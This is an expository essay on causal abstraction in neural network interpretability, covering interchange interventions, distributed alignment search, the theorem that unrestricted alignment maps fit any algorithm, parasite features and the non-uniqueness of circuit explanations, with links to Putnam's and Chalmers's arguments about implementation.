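Geiger and colleagues think we can treat most familiar computational models as causal models. In a Turing machine, for instance, the variables are the tape cells, and an intervention holds a cell at one symbol so that the machine can't rewrite it. They also stress that their definition of implementation relates two mathematical models, so a claim about a physical object has to start with a causal model of that object. For a network on a digital chip, researchers normally start with the weights and activations and take the mappings from voltages to bits and from bits to numbers for granted.

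### Groups of neurons as variables

The simplest way to connect a network to an algorithm is to let groups of neurons stand for the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, break this down into three operations. For the small network, they work as follows:

1. Ignore the variables that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, which here are the four units of the second hidden layer.
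2. Merge the remaining variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm. The first two units of the first layer stand for the first pair's result, and the last two for the second pair's.
3. Merge values that mean the same thing. For each pair of units, 0, 0 becomes "same", while 1, 0 and 0, 1 both become "different".

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if interventions on the two then have matching effects. The condition is:

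τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and run that. Both procedures must give the same result. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate this condition in category theory, a general mathematics of processes and how they combine. Lorenz and Tull note that there is still no consensus on which of several closely related versions suits which situation.

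The condition covers only interventions we can translate. No input makes the network's first two units both equal 1, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 can't both be positive. If we forced both to 1, a rule that equal units mean "same" would give the wrong answer, because the later units would respond as if the pair differed by 2. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues leave the mapping undefined for values no input produces, so this failure doesn't count against the algorithm.

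### Swapping values between inputs

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, and replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. Each value we insert is therefore one the network produces itself.

In one example, the base input is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source input is 0, 0, 1, 0. The tester copies the values of the first two units in the first layer from the source run into the base run.

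| Run | First layer | Second layer | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first two units | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm's two results are "different" and "same" on the base input, and "same" and "different" on the source input. Both inputs originally give "no". If we copy the first result from the source into the base run, both results are "same", so the algorithm predicts "yes". The network's output is also "yes".

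The match depends on the inputs being 0s and 1s. On the input 0.01, 0, 5, 0, the numbers in each pair differ, so the algorithm returns "yes". But the network outputs about 0.03, which means "no". So a claim that a network implements an algorithm should specify the inputs it covers.

With sixteen bases and sixteen sources, there are 256 possible swaps of the first pair's result, and all 256 give the output the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do so is called the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, which here is 100%. If we let the first unit alone stand for the first pair's result, the IIA falls to 176 out of 256, or 69%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It falls because that unit is zero when the pair is (0, 1) as well as when the two numbers are equal, so copying it doesn't always copy the result.

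A low score can also mean that the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the unit that calculates x4 − x3 is stuck at zero, as in the damaged network discussed earlier. The IIA for the original algorithm is then 75%, while the rival algorithm that checks whether the third number is no greater than the fourth scores 100%. We therefore can't tell from a score of around 70% whether we have the wrong algorithm or the wrong group of neurons.

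The running-count reading fails more completely, because no group of hidden units can hold the count after three inputs. Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction doesn't hold for a grouping if two inputs produce the same internal values but the algorithm requires different values for them.

### Directions instead of neurons

Grouping neurons works for the small network because its designers kept the two pairs apart. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how grouping can fail, using an even smaller network that computes logical "and".

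The algorithm stores its two inputs, x1 and x2, separately and outputs "true" if both are 1. The network has two hidden neurons. One calculates 0.94x1 − 0.34x2 and the other calculates 0.34x1 + 0.94x2. The output unit adds these two values and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means "true". The network gives the right answer for all four combinations of inputs.

Now take 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source. Copying the first stored input from the source should give 1, 1 and so "true". But copying the first neuron doesn't have this effect:

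| Run | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |

Each neuron mixes the two inputs, because the weights rotate them by 20 degrees. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the first and second coordinates are exactly x1 and x2. We can then copy the first coordinate from the source and rotate the result forward. The neurons now take the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true".

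The network did store the two inputs, but each as a direction across both neurons. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after we re-describe the activations, for example in terms of such directions. The function that re-describes them, called the alignment map, must be invertible so that we can always recover the original activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the map layer by layer, with a separate invertible function for each layer.

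### Learning the rotation

For the "and" network, we could work out the right rotation from the weights. In a trained network we usually can't, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation from examples. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many rotated coordinates will stand for each of the algorithm's variables.
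2. Pick a base input and one or more sources, and use the algorithm to find what the output should be after the swap.
3. Rotate the layer's activations, copy the chosen coordinates from the sources, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The weights of the network don't change.
5. Repeat this over many examples, then measure the IIA.

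Geiger and colleagues tried this on networks they had trained to match pairs. A random list of numbers represented each object, and the networks gave the right answer every time, even for objects not in the training data. In the first layer of a network with sixteen neurons per layer, the IIA for the three-step algorithm was 100% when eight rotated coordinates represented each pair's result, and 88% when only one did. Both figures are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

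The scores were much lower in later layers, between 51% and 67% in the second and around 50% in the third. Perhaps the networks had already combined the two results by then, so each pair's result could no longer be copied separately.

Groups of individual neurons did worse in the first layer. The best grouping the researchers found by trial and error had an IIA of 60%. When they replaced the learned rotation with the nearest map that used only whole neurons, the IIA was 73%.

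This is good evidence that the rotation found structure that the other methods missed, but it doesn't prove that no group of neurons would work. The trial-and-error search covered only runs of neighbouring neurons, and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. It also evidently missed the grouping that scored 73%. An exhaustive search would take a lot of computation, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from 32.

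Another algorithm that solves the task stores only the first object's identity and does the rest of the work in the last step. Its IIA in the first layer was close to 50%, so the test can reject an algorithm even when it gives the right answers. An algorithm that computes only the first pair's result, then uses that result and the other two objects to reach the verdict, scored up to 99%. It isn't really a rival to the three-step algorithm, because we get it from that algorithm by ignoring the second pair's result.

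Geiger and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ by one word. For example, if someone is in a taxi, it follows that they are in a car, but if someone is not playing a sitar, it doesn't follow that they are not playing an instrument. The proposed algorithm finds how the two words are related, checks for a negation, and reverses the relation if it finds one. The algorithm's IIA was 100% in the ninth layer.

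That result doesn't establish that BERT had worked out the relation between the words by this layer, because copying the words themselves would also copy their relation. The researchers then learned a second rotation within the coordinates taken to represent the relation, and found that they could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97% to 98%. They concluded that these coordinates held the two words themselves, not a representation of their relation.

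The same check on the pair-matching networks gave an IIA of about 50%, so those networks seem to have stored "same" or "different" without the identity of the objects. The result for pair matching is therefore considerably stronger than the one for BERT, although both algorithms scored 100% on the main test.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to networks with random weights, which couldn't do the pair-matching task. The search couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They take the experiment as a check that the method can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The experiment also suggests that a large enough search can find a partial match in a network that has learned nothing, which is a reason to compare any reported IIA with that of an untrained network.

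### Mirrored causal structure

Chalmers held that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Geiger and colleagues present abstraction under translation as a precise version of this idea. The condition on interventions specifies what has to match, and the alignment map and groupings specify which physical changes correspond to which formal ones.

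Geiger and colleagues' version is more permissive than Chalmers's in one respect. Chalmers's automata need a separate physical region for each component, but in the "and" network, both variables use both neurons. Geiger and colleagues instead require independence under intervention, which means that we can change one variable without changing the others, and that the order in which we change two variables doesn't matter. This is one way to specify the weaker kind of independence that Chalmers thought might be enough. It also explains why most people accept rotated directions as a fair reading of a network, since rotated coordinates meet this requirement as well as separate neurons would.

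However, some much stranger re-descriptions also pass the test. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate parts. One records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit uses this record. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it.

The circuit has no separate result for the second pair, but we can recover one from the first pair's result and the verdict. A verdict of "yes" means that the second pair matches if the first pair does, and differs if the first pair differs. This re-description is reversible, so it is a legitimate alignment map if we allow every invertible function.

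On the base 1, 0, 1, 1, the record is "different" and the verdict is "no", so the recovered result for the second pair is "same". If we copy the first pair's result, "same", from the source 0, 0, 1, 0, both results are now "same". To translate this back into the circuit, we have to set the record to "same" and the verdict to "yes". The output is then "yes", as the three-step algorithm predicts.

The circuit passes the test only because the alignment map compares the two results. This is a milder version of the problem with Putnam's rock, where whoever wrote the mapping had to do the whole computation. Here the circuit itself produces the right verdict from its inputs, and the map does only the comparison.

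Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that such a circuit does implement the algorithm, because the map lets us control the circuit completely in the algorithm's terms. They think the intuition that it doesn't is about what makes a good explanation. But this seems to me to leave out too much of what people mean when they ask which algorithm a network runs. They usually want to know whether the network itself combines the two results, and nothing in this circuit does.

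### Which alignment maps to allow

A rotation couldn't produce the strange re-description of the circuit, because we can't compute whether two results agree by taking a weighted sum of them. So whether the circuit implements the algorithm depends on which alignment maps we allow, and the definition leaves this choice open. We could allow only maps that keep neurons separate, only rotations, any invertible linear function, or any invertible function.

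Most researchers allow only linear maps. One reason is that distributed alignment search would work with non-linear maps but would be harder to run efficiently. A better reason is that later parts of a network start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can easily use information that is available in that form. This resembles the argument for grouping voltages by how the next gate responds.

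That is a reason to expect linear structure, but it doesn't prove that networks use nothing else. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that had learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size, so one direction could represent the same symbol at several positions. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could miss this structure. Allowing every invertible map would avoid that problem, but Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, the definition then no longer rules out any algorithm.

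## Can every network be matched to every algorithm?

If we allow every invertible alignment map, we can match a network to every algorithm that gives the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues proved this in 2025 under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Every layer preserves the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
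3. Every layer can lead to every output. For each possible output, some setting of the layer's activations makes it the network's clear first choice.
4. The network is big enough. Each variable of the algorithm can have a neuron of its own, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

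Their Theorem 1 states that under these assumptions some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) with that map is 100%, even if we swap several variables at once or insert values from an earlier swap.

### Building a map that always works

We can follow the proof on the tiny "and" network, which outputs "true" if its two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8. The obvious reading is that the network stores both inputs and then combines them. This reading relies on a 20-degree rotation.

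A different algorithm also computes "and". It first checks whether the two inputs are the same, then outputs "true" if they are and the first input is 1. But no linear alignment map can match this algorithm to the network. With 1, 0 as the base, copying one coordinate from a source would have to produce "true" when the source is 0, 0 or 1, 1 and "false" when it is 0, 1 or 1, 0. No weighted sum of the inputs separates the sources that way.

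An unrestricted map can do it:

1. Number the inputs. Let 0, 0 be 1; let 0, 1 be 2; let 1, 0 be 3; and let 1, 1 be 4.
2. Re-describe the activations that each input produces as a pair of coordinates, both equal to the input's number. On the input 1, 0 the neurons take the values 0.94 and 0.34, which become 3, 3.
3. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's variable, so that 1 and 4 mean "same" and 2 and 3 mean "different". The second coordinate stands for nothing in the algorithm, but it keeps a record of the base input.
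4. Copying the first coordinate from another input gives a mixed pair such as 1, 3, which no input produces. The map has to turn this pair back into activations, and so far nothing determines which ones. Work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

| Base | Source | Pair after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activations chosen | Sum minus 1.8 |
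|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | true | 1, 1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | true | 1, 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 4 | false | 0, 0.1 | −1.7 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | false | 0.1, 0 | −1.7 |

If each of the twelve mixed pairs gets its own activations, the map stays invertible, and all sixteen combinations of base and source give the answer the algorithm predicts.

In this construction, the second assumption lets us tell from the activations which input the network received, and the third guarantees that suitable activations exist for every answer. The fourth provides the spare coordinate. We need the fifth for swaps in which the base and the source are the same input, because such a swap changes nothing and the network gives its own answer.

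The first matters when there are infinitely many inputs. A countable set of inputs gives only countably many mixed pairs, while uncountably many real-valued activations lead to any given output, so there are always unused ones left. (A chip has only finitely many settings, but a layer of 1,000 sixteen-bit activations has 2<sup>16,000</sup>.) For a deeper network, the proof repeats the construction one layer at a time.

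The theorem doesn't apply to some networks. The first layer of the small network that matches pairs discards information, producing the same activations on 0, 0, 0, 0 as on 1, 1, 1, 1. This violates the second assumption, so the theorem gives us no reason to say that the network keeps a running count.

Language models are less likely to be exceptions to this result. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all its inputs distinct with probability 1, if we treat its activations as exact real numbers. The third assumption fails if a language model has tokens that no activations could make its top prediction, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

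### What interventions add to Putnam's argument

The new theorem has much the same form as Putnam's result for systems with fixed inputs and outputs. Both arguments assume that the system and the algorithm agree on inputs and outputs, and both need states that differ whenever the inputs do. Both also group states that have nothing in common, as we did when we let 1 and 4 mean "same". In both, whoever writes the mapping must first work out the algorithm's answers.

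But Putnam's mapping only had to fit what the system did when left alone. The new kind of map also fits what happens when someone changes a state halfway through. When we set both hidden neurons to 1, the output unit gets 0.2 without any relabelling of its answer. Chalmers dismissed the rock mapping by requiring true counterfactuals, but that requirement doesn't rule out this map, because its claims about what would happen after a swap are true.

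The map does this by defining which physical change counts as a change to the variable. If the base is (1, 0), setting the variable to "same" moves the neurons from (0.94, 0.34) to (1, 1). If the base is (1, 1), it moves them from (0.60, 1.28) to (1, 1.1). The map groups these two changes only because both lead to the answer we wanted, and nothing about the network connects them.

Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions would exclude this map, but it would also exclude the 20-degree rotation. The remaining option is to limit how complicated the map can be.

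### Trained maps on untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest kept the neurons as they were and searched for the best group of them. Another rotated the space of activations. The most flexible was a neural network in which every step can be exactly reversed. It could bend the space as well as rotate it.

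They first used the pair-matching task, with each object represented by a list of four numbers, and a trained network with three layers of sixteen neurons each. With rotations, the IIA for the three-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, much as Geiger and colleagues had found, but with the reversible network it was close to 100% in every layer. So the later layers had seemed to stop holding the two results separately partly because of the choice of map.

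A network with random weights can't do the task, but the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in its first layer, where guessing would give about 50%. During training, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

For the algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, IIA stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible network was too small, because further tests suggested that the activations do contain the first object's identity. This fits the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but doesn't specify how large it must be. The map's task also seems harder for this algorithm. Swapping a "same" or "different" result involves only two values, but after an object is swapped, the new object still has to be compared with the base's second one. So tests with maps of limited size could still distinguish this algorithm from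 the others, even though the theorem rules this out for maps of unlimited size.

The second set of experiments used indirect object identification, a standard test for language models. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

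Sutter and colleagues tested models from the Pythia family with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only those with 160 million or more learned the task. But a reversible network could match the algorithm to models of every size, including the two that never learned the task, and the match was perfect when the models had random weights. The fully trained small models matched less well than the untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the reversible network to extract.

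For the largest model, they also compared maps at different stages of training. The model began to do the task around step 3,000. A reversible network with eight layers had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, while those with one or two layers reached it only later in training. Rotations approached that level only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's performance much more closely.

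An untrained model passes this test because its activations still contain the sentence, and for each name, some activations make its random later layers output that name. The map learns which activations those are. But when the base and the source are the same sentence, swapping through an invertible map changes nothing, so the model gives the same wrong answer it would give without the swap. A perfect score is possible only if the test leaves out such swaps. Strictly speaking, these models don't implement the algorithm even on the liberal definition, because they violate the fifth assumption.

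The maps worked on prompts outside their training data, but they failed when the names were also new. So they had learned a lot about particular names and probably little about how the model handles names in general.

Sutter and colleagues describe a non-linear representation dilemma, in which linear maps may miss something but unrestricted maps rule nothing out. There is no agreed way to balance a map's complexity against its score. They compare this to an older, unresolved argument about probes, where a powerful enough probe may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the network represents. They lean towards linear maps for indirect object identification, but say they can't justify the preference formally. Even their linear maps sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that these maps were also learning some of the task.

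### Implementing without explaining

One could also accept the theorem but deny that it is a serious problem. Geiger and colleagues are willing to count contrived maps as implementations, but they treat whether an implementation explains anything as a further question. They think the best way to approach that question is to look at generalisation and prediction.

Their general view of explanation doesn't by itself exclude contrived maps. On this view, to explain something is to find what makes a difference to it, to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and to make some control over it possible, at least in principle. The contrived map for the "and" network lets us do all of this. We can use it to work out which activations to set to get the effect of changing the "same" variable, and it's right in all sixteen cases.

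Only the 20-degree rotation lets us make predictions for new inputs. Suppose we give the network the new input 0.9, 1. The rotation still recovers both numbers, so we can predict the effect of copying either one into another run. The contrived map has no entry for this input. To add one, someone would have to work out the right answers for all the new combinations.

Trained maps are a harder case because they make some predictions. The maps for indirect object identification predicted correctly for new prompts but not for new names. Anyone defending the reply therefore has to say how far a map must generalise before the algorithm explains anything, and the answer may be a matter of degree.

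Like Putnam's result, the reply also makes it less informative to say that a model implements the Clock algorithm. Any model that adds and meets the five assumptions implements every method of addition that gives the same answers and fits inside it. Researchers who say that a model uses one particular method presumably mean something stronger, and on this view they should say that the algorithm explains the model's behaviour.

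Claims about representation also become easy to make. Geiger and colleagues hold that what an internal state represents depends partly on which algorithm the system implements, and they acknowledge that lax rules for mappings may lead to too many such claims. In the "and" network, the first coordinate of the contrived map would be a candidate for representing "the inputs are the same", although the network's weights never use that fact. So we can't use what the states represent to choose between the two algorithms until we've decided which maps to accept.

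Still, this is far from Searle's view that computation depends on an observer. Once we've fixed a map, the network determines whether that map correctly predicts the effects of new swaps. Geiger and colleagues can therefore concede that implementation is nearly trivial and still distinguish objectively between good and bad accounts of what a network does.

### Linking two unrelated directions

The theorem's construction needs a map that can assign unrelated activations to every combination of values, which linear maps can't do. But linear maps can still make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose we add one neuron to some layer of a copy of this model. The neuron's activation is −1 if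 the subject is masculine and 1 if it's feminine, but it has no outgoing connections, so the copy always gives the same output as the original. Both models continue "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

Suppose the same layer also has a direction for grammatical number, where a value above zero leads to "are", and both sentences have the value −0.5. We rotate the activations so that one coordinate lies halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction, at 45 degrees to each, and copy this coordinate's value from one sentence to the other.

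| Run | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man ..." | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman ..." | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base with the source's 45-degree coordinate | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ by 2 on the gender neuron, and the swap adds half of that difference to each quantity. The model never uses the gender neuron, yet this intervention makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

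*Parasite Features* defines the two kinds of direction in general terms. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from inputs that lack it, with a clear margin on each side. A steering direction changes the output predictably when we push the activations past a threshold. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it appears to show that the network uses a variable, but does so by linking a discriminative direction to a causally independent steering direction.

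A rotation reads a difference along one direction and writes it back along the same direction, so it can pass on at most half of the difference in gender. If the neuron's values were −0.25 and 0.25, the number would rise by at most 0.25 and the verb would still be "is". Other invertible linear maps can read along one direction, write along another, and amplify what they read. Such a map could double the difference of 0.5 and raise the number from −0.5 to 0.5.

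The amplification has to be strong enough to carry every activation across the threshold when the two inputs differ in the property. It also has to be weak enough that small differences between inputs of the same class don't carry anything across. A suitable value exists if:

gap / spread > (maximum + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The gap is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold. The spread is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class. The maximum is the largest absolute value of any input along the steering direction. The margin is the distance of each class from the midpoint of the discriminative direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can then link the two directions, whether or not the network links them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions,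 one of which is that the margin exceeds the maximum plus the threshold.

Both proofs also assume that the network and the algorithm agree when nobody intervenes, which isn't true in the gender example. An algorithm that uses a plural verb after a feminine subject would write "The woman next to the counter are", and the model wouldn't. Copying a sentence's value into the same sentence would therefore expose the mismatch, just as it would for an untrained Pythia model. This test wouldn't help when the model already gives the algorithm's answers.

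### Grammar and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models, using rotations and a slightly more flexible kind of map. The second kind rotates the whole space and then applies another linear map to two of the coordinates, so it can read along one direction and write along another.

In the grammar experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained each map to make a subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. They then measured how much an intervention raised the probability of the intended verb form relative to the other form, using 50 pairs of sentences not used in training. In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent one. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, the flexible map raised the relative probability by a factor of about 17, compared with about 8 for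 the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the factor was about 12 for both. The GPT-2 Medium result is a reason to be cautious about rotations, which most studies of this kind rely on, although the researchers don't claim to know what caused it.

These parasites are harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. But an earlier benchmark for interpretability methods did propose that language models might carry digits when they add, as people do. In 27 + 64, the last digits add up to 11, so a person would carry a 1 into the tens. To test whether a model does the same, we can copy the carry value, which is 0, from 18 + 11 into the model's computation of 27 + 64. If the model has a variable for the carry, its answer should change from 91 to 81.

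Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99% of these problems, had failed this test with rotations. It passed with the more flexible map, most clearly in layer 20. Someone who saw only this score would probably conclude that the model carries a 1 as people do, and that rotations were too simple to find the carry.

Three further checks suggest otherwise:

- In the two coordinates that the map had found, one diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, while the other diagonal changed the answer. When the researchers used the same kind of map on real agreement between subject and verb, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms.
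- Removing the two coordinates from the model left its accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing two random directions also left it at about 99.1%.
- The researchers trained new maps in which the carry changed the answer by some other number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every one of them worked at least 96.6% of the time.

The last check is the most convincing, because a method that can make the carry add 7 as easily as 10 gives no reason to think that the model's own carry adds 10. The removal test is weaker because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out. They also note that the model may still represent the carry non-linearly, so the experiment doesn't show that the variable is absent.

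A map can also have this problem and still score well on new examples. In another experiment, the same kind of map let the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged the sentence positive or negative. It made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other, even though none of the topic words or adjectives in the test had appeared in the map's training data. This map therefore worked on new words, unlike the maps for indirect object identification, which had failed on new names.

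### Interpretability illusions

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had raised a similar concern about swaps along a direction, which they called interpretability illusions. *Parasite Features* describes an illusion as a combination of two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, so it lies in the null space of the later computation. Moving the activations along the other would change the output, but that direction doesn't normally distinguish the inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between these two changes the output as if the network used the difference between the inputs. Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful because they exploit the null space.

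Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may lie partly in the null space too. In the "and" network, for example, the output unit adds the two neurons, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on it. The network stores x1 along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is 0.64 × (1, 1) plus 0.30 × (1, −1). The second part has no effect on the output. Swapping x1 changes that part too, but this is no reason to doubt that the network stores and uses x1.

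The reply seems right that overlap with the null space isn't enough to make a variable spurious, since otherwise we would have to reject some of the clearest cases of genuine variables. But it doesn't show that parasite features are genuine, because they needn't involve the null space. The model may use the discriminative direction for another purpose, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it may normally use the steering direction too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore treat Makelov's illusions as a special case and attribute the fault to the two directions being unrelated in the model's own computation.

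This is a better diagnosis, but it relies on causal independence, which they define only informally. They think two properties are usually causally independent if the properties are conceptually unrelated, as gender and verb number are in English, or if moving along the discriminative direction does not change the steering threshold.

The first condition works for grammar because we know the rules of English. It doesn't work for addition, because a carry and an increase of ten are conceptually related, and the researchers wanted to find out whether the model connects them. The second condition requires further experiments on the model. A high IIA, even with a linear map, doesn't show whether the model already had a link between the carry and the tens digit or the map created it.

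## How many circuits and algorithms fit the same network?

Sutter and colleagues' theorem needs very flexible alignment maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether a stricter test, limited to whole neurons and on-off values, would leave only one explanation of a network. They listed the possible explanations of some very small networks and counted how many passed the field's own tests.

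They call an explanation identifiable if it's the only one that meets the chosen criteria. They count two explanations as incompatible if both cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but either give different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers can start by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network that still does the task without the rest, and then work out what each neuron in it computes. They can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables, as in distributed alignment search. Méloux and colleagues call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

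The strategies have different tests. A circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the whole network. To interpret the circuit, Méloux and colleagues assigned each neuron a logic gate and a threshold that separates values read as 0 from those read as 1. The interpretation passes if every neuron's value matches its gate's output for the values of the neurons that feed into it. In the algorithm-first strategy, an algorithm passes if its interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

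Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute exclusive OR. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. Each had an average of 535.8 valid readings, for a total of about 45,500. For the algorithm-first strategy, they tried only two algorithms, but both passed, and their steps could be assigned to neurons in 159 ways.

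### What a high count can mean

These numbers look terrible for the uniqueness thesis, but a high count can mean very different things:

- **Redundancy:** the network contains several mechanisms that can do the task, and all of them are really there.
- **Redescription:** the network has one mechanism, which the explanations describe in different ways.
- **Weak tests:** some of the explanations are wrong, but the tests don't detect this.

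Redundancy doesn't refute the uniqueness thesis, because a network that does something twice can still have one definite computation. If several explanations pass a weak test, that doesn't refute the thesis either, because a better test might rule out all but one. Different descriptions of a network refute it only if they are real rivals, like the AND and OR readings of Shagrir's gate, and not the same algorithm in different words.

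Méloux and colleagues give enough detail about another exclusive-OR network to begin sorting its explanations this way, though they don't do so themselves. The network had 59 working circuits with 114,230 readings in total, and they list all 24 readings of one circuit.

Many of the 24 readings differ because of thresholds. One first-layer neuron has its lowest value when both inputs are 1, a middle value when one of them is, and its highest value when neither is. It computes "not both" with a threshold of −0.003 and "neither" with a threshold of 0.321. Another neuron in the same layer can be read in the same two ways. In half of the readings, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second computes "neither", and in the other half it's the other way round. Both neurons are examples of Shagrir's three-range gate in a trained network.

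Other readings all pass only because the test never covers the cases where they differ. Two of them, for example, differ only about the output neuron. In one, the output is 1 whenever the first of the two neurons feeding it is 0. In the other, the second neuron must also be 1. These readings disagree only when both neurons are 0, which no input produces. But we could produce that combination with an interchange intervention, by running the network on 0, 1 and copying in the second neuron's value from a run on 1, 1. The output would be 1 under one reading and 0 under the other, so at least one of them would fail.

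The algorithm-first counts for this network are much smaller. Four of the 56 formulas for exclusive OR passed, with twelve assignments to neurons between them. The four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value of a neuron they call 1. For example, "not both, and at least one" becomes "not (both or neither)", using the same neurons. One pair also repeats a check that the other makes only once. The two real differences are in location. Either of two first-layer neurons could be where the network checks for "at least one", and in the pair with the repeated check, either of two second-layer neurons could be where it combines the first-layer results. These alternatives may be redundancy on a small scale.

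So the totals overstate how many rival explanations there are. They are large partly because choices multiply. If each of five neurons had three acceptable gates, a single circuit would have 243 readings. The totals also include circuits that aren't minimal, so a circuit that still works with a harmless extra connection is counted twice. However, the search missed any reading in which several neurons together represent one gate.

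### Size, training and noise

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers left out denser circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment of an algorithm to neurons.

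Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. Perhaps a network that computes several gates has fewer neurons to spare for each. Training to a lower error had little effect. The number of algorithms that passed fell modestly once the error was at or below 0.00001, while the numbers of circuits and readings were lower only in poorly trained networks. Some untrained networks with random weights happen to compute a gate, and they also had multiple explanations.

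Adding random noise to the training inputs had mixed effects. The table gives averages per network.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Working circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Readings per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Total readings | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Algorithms that passed | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Assignments of algorithms to neurons | 9.86 | 9.89 |

Noise nearly halved the number of circuits but made it easier to interpret each one in many different ways. The differences in the last two rows are too small to draw conclusions from.

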